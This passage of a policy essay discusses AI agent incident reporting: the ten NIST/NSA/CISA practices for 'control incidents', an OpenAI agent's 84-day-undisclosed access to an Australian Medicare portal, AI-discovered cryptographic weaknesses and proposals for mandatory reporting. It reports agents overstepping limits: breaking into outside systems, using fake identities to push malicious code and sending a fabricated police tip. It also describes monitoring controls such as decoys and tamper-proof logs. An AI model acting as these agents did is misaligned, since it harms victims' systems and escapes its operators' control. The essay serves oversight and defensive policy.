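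If the first company to have such an accident had told the others at once, they could have checked their own test environments. But a company can only report accidents it knows about. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

### The ten incident practices

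The government's main answer to these accidents so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, explicit or implicit, that its operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A separate category covers near-misses, which had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents. According to the National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.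 A control incident need not involve hacking, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could qualify.

The definition covers most of the cases from July, including Mythos 5's use of fake identities to push malicious code into a public project, which nobody had told it to do. But when GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to attack in UK AISI's simulation, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, so a developer could argue that the operator had authorised whatever came next. Because the definition says "significant", a developer could also argue that it excludes small violations.

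The definition also excludes an agent that breaks into a system because an attacker slipped it malicious instructions. This makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, since break-ins with and without an attacker have different causes. It is less helpful right after a break-in, when the developer may not yet know whether an attacker was involved. Companies would do better to report the break-in before trying to classify it.

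Seven of the practices concern preparation, detection, response and recovery. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. They recommend planting decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and keeping logs that the agent can't alter. After an incident, humans and models from a different family should check the facts, and developers should replay the event to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The agencies also advise against retraining that only teaches a model to misbehave less visibly.

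The last three practices are about reporting. A developer should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. After making any legally required reports, the developer can voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Those reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, because other developers learn little from knowing only that a system was compromised. Finally, developers should share information publicly.

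TechRadar's article objects that the document addresses only the companies running the agents, not the victims. That is slightly unfair, because the practices do call for notifying victims, but they offer little guidance on what a hospital or agency should do after getting such a notice. The article's more technical complaint seems right. The recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act on other people's systems.

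NIST regards this as early work. It plans to revise its general guide to incident response and set up a group for organisations to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind those plans warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can respond. So far, though, people have taken weeks to discover incidents.

### The Medicare portal

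In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by TechRadar's count.

That puts the access on 18 June, so at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about it. Between 10 and 40 more passed before it told Australia, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring that victims be told within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the second period to three days, but would not have shortened the first.

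OpenAI could have sent a short provisional notice while it investigated. A company has some excuse for taking a few days, because it has to establish which system the agent reached and whether the access was real, and a false alarm to a foreign government is embarrassing. But evidence can be lost during the delay. If an agency keeps its detailed logs for 90 days, for example, a warning 84 days after the access leaves it six days to save them.

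The ten practices came out five weeks after OpenAI's late notice, so they couldn't have prevented the delay. Following them would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia, but a company that prefers to wait can ignore them.

### The encryption warnings

The disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses went much better. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A model that is good at mathematics might find a shortcut. No patch can repair a method broken this way, so everyone who uses it has to switch to another, which can take years.

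On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The cryptographers noted that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

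Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. A US official said the warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

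The information reached people who could use it. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Microsoft, backed the NSA's guidance the same day. Matthew Prince, who heads Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, confirmed that officials had briefed the company on something important but said he couldn't yet give all the details (ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). As with the BIOS, a few companies can change the encryption that millions of other people use without those people needing to know the secret.

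The public part of the warning was less successful. The NSA called the combination of AI and quantum computing a "significant threat", a phrase repeated in The Korea Herald's headline, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). On the same day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* assessed that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but a bank's security chief could easily have read one and missed the other. The Paypers pointed out that the joint statement also contained no technical requirements or timelines for the upgrade. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly.

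The NSA did publish more specific guidance for the government's most sensitive networks. It told their operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some commonly used to secure websites and sign software. It did not say that any of these had been weakened, so outsiders had to guess.

A vague warning can still be useful here, because the remedy is the same whichever method is weak. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to the NSA. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and a practical attack is z years away, the owner is already too late when

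x + y > z.

Medical records that must stay private for 20 years, on a system that takes five years to upgrade, are at risk from any attack that arrives within 25 years. A credible hint that such an attack will arrive sooner than expected is a reason for the system's owner to start upgrading now, even without knowing how much sooner. But an owner of several systems can't tell from the hint which one to upgrade first, and the missing details would help with that decision.

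How much the disclosures will reduce the threat is hard to estimate. Trump had already signed an order in June giving agencies until 2030 and 2031 to upgrade their most important systems, and in March Google had moved its recommended deadline forward to 2029. The December warning therefore helps only to the extent that it makes upgrades happen sooner. As far as anyone has disclosed, the companies made the discoveries themselves, so the benefit can't be credited to federal testing. But the NSA did choose to warn people about weaknesses it might instead have exploited, whereas many cryptographers suspect it did the opposite with Dual_EC.

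News of a mathematical discovery by a company's own model travelled faster than news of an agent's break-in to a foreign health portal. This isn't surprising, because reporting the discovery makes a company look impressive and responsible, while reporting the break-in makes it look careless and may get it sued. Voluntary channels will probably continue to work best for information that companies are happy to share.

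### Legal protection

Better legal protection would make it less risky for companies to share embarrassing reports. The main model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protected companies that shared technical signs of a cyberattack in the prescribed way from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing. The government could not release the information under FOIA or use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025 and restored it that November only for a short time, so it was an unreliable basis for long-term plans.

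The 2015 law also fits AI awkwardly because it was written for technical traces like those an agent's break-in leaves. A finding that a new model can guide someone through making a pathogen leaves no such traces, and neither does a near-miss that never touched an outside system.

Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, especially about distillation, and on when the public could obtain what companies tell the government. Export controls are a realistic concern because Commerce used them in June to cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees. An engineer might reasonably want a lawyer's opinion before describing a dangerous capability to a foreign colleague at another company, and getting one takes time.

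The ten practices may make companies more cautious about what they share. The practices are formally voluntary, but the National Law Review article expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that the findings stay confidential in court. A company that follows this advice has a reason to leave its most candid analysis, the part other developers could learn from, out of a report to CAISSI.

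If reporting an accident gave a developer full immunity from liability, the developer would have less reason to prevent accidents. A narrower rule would bar anyone from using the report as evidence but still let victims sue over the harm and prove it from other records.

### The case for mandatory reporting

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, an ongoing exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The case for compulsion is much stronger for reporting, because a law can require a company to state that its agent entered a hospital's network on a certain date, but nobody can force the company to contribute insight to an exchange.

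Existing reporting duties are poorly suited to cases like the Medicare portal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, a loss of control counts mainly if it causes death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to report an agent that quietly entered a government portal. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a 72-hour deadline, but only for catastrophic risks.

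A modest team could read all the reports that a lower threshold would produce. The usual objection is that companies would flood the government with trivial reports, or have lawyers write them so carefully that they contain no useful information. The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing shows that collecting data is not enough. But even if TechRadar is right that there were over 80 incidents, and they all happened in four months, that is about 20 a month across four companies, which is few by the standards of ordinary cybersecurity.

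A more serious problem is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and a strict duty to report gives it a reason not to look. The law would also have to require adequate monitoring and treat a long failure to detect an incident as a violation. In the Medicare case, detection took longer than notification, no matter when in August OpenAI learned of the access.

Aviation separates accidents from near-misses well. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing the lessons.

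An AI version could require developers to notify the victim and the government within 72 hours whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no harm has occurred. Reports of near-misses would stay voluntary and confidential. CAISI would be a better recipient for them than the NSA because it doesn't regulate companies or spy on anyone, provided it could keep the reports from officials who might use them against a company the White House dislikes.
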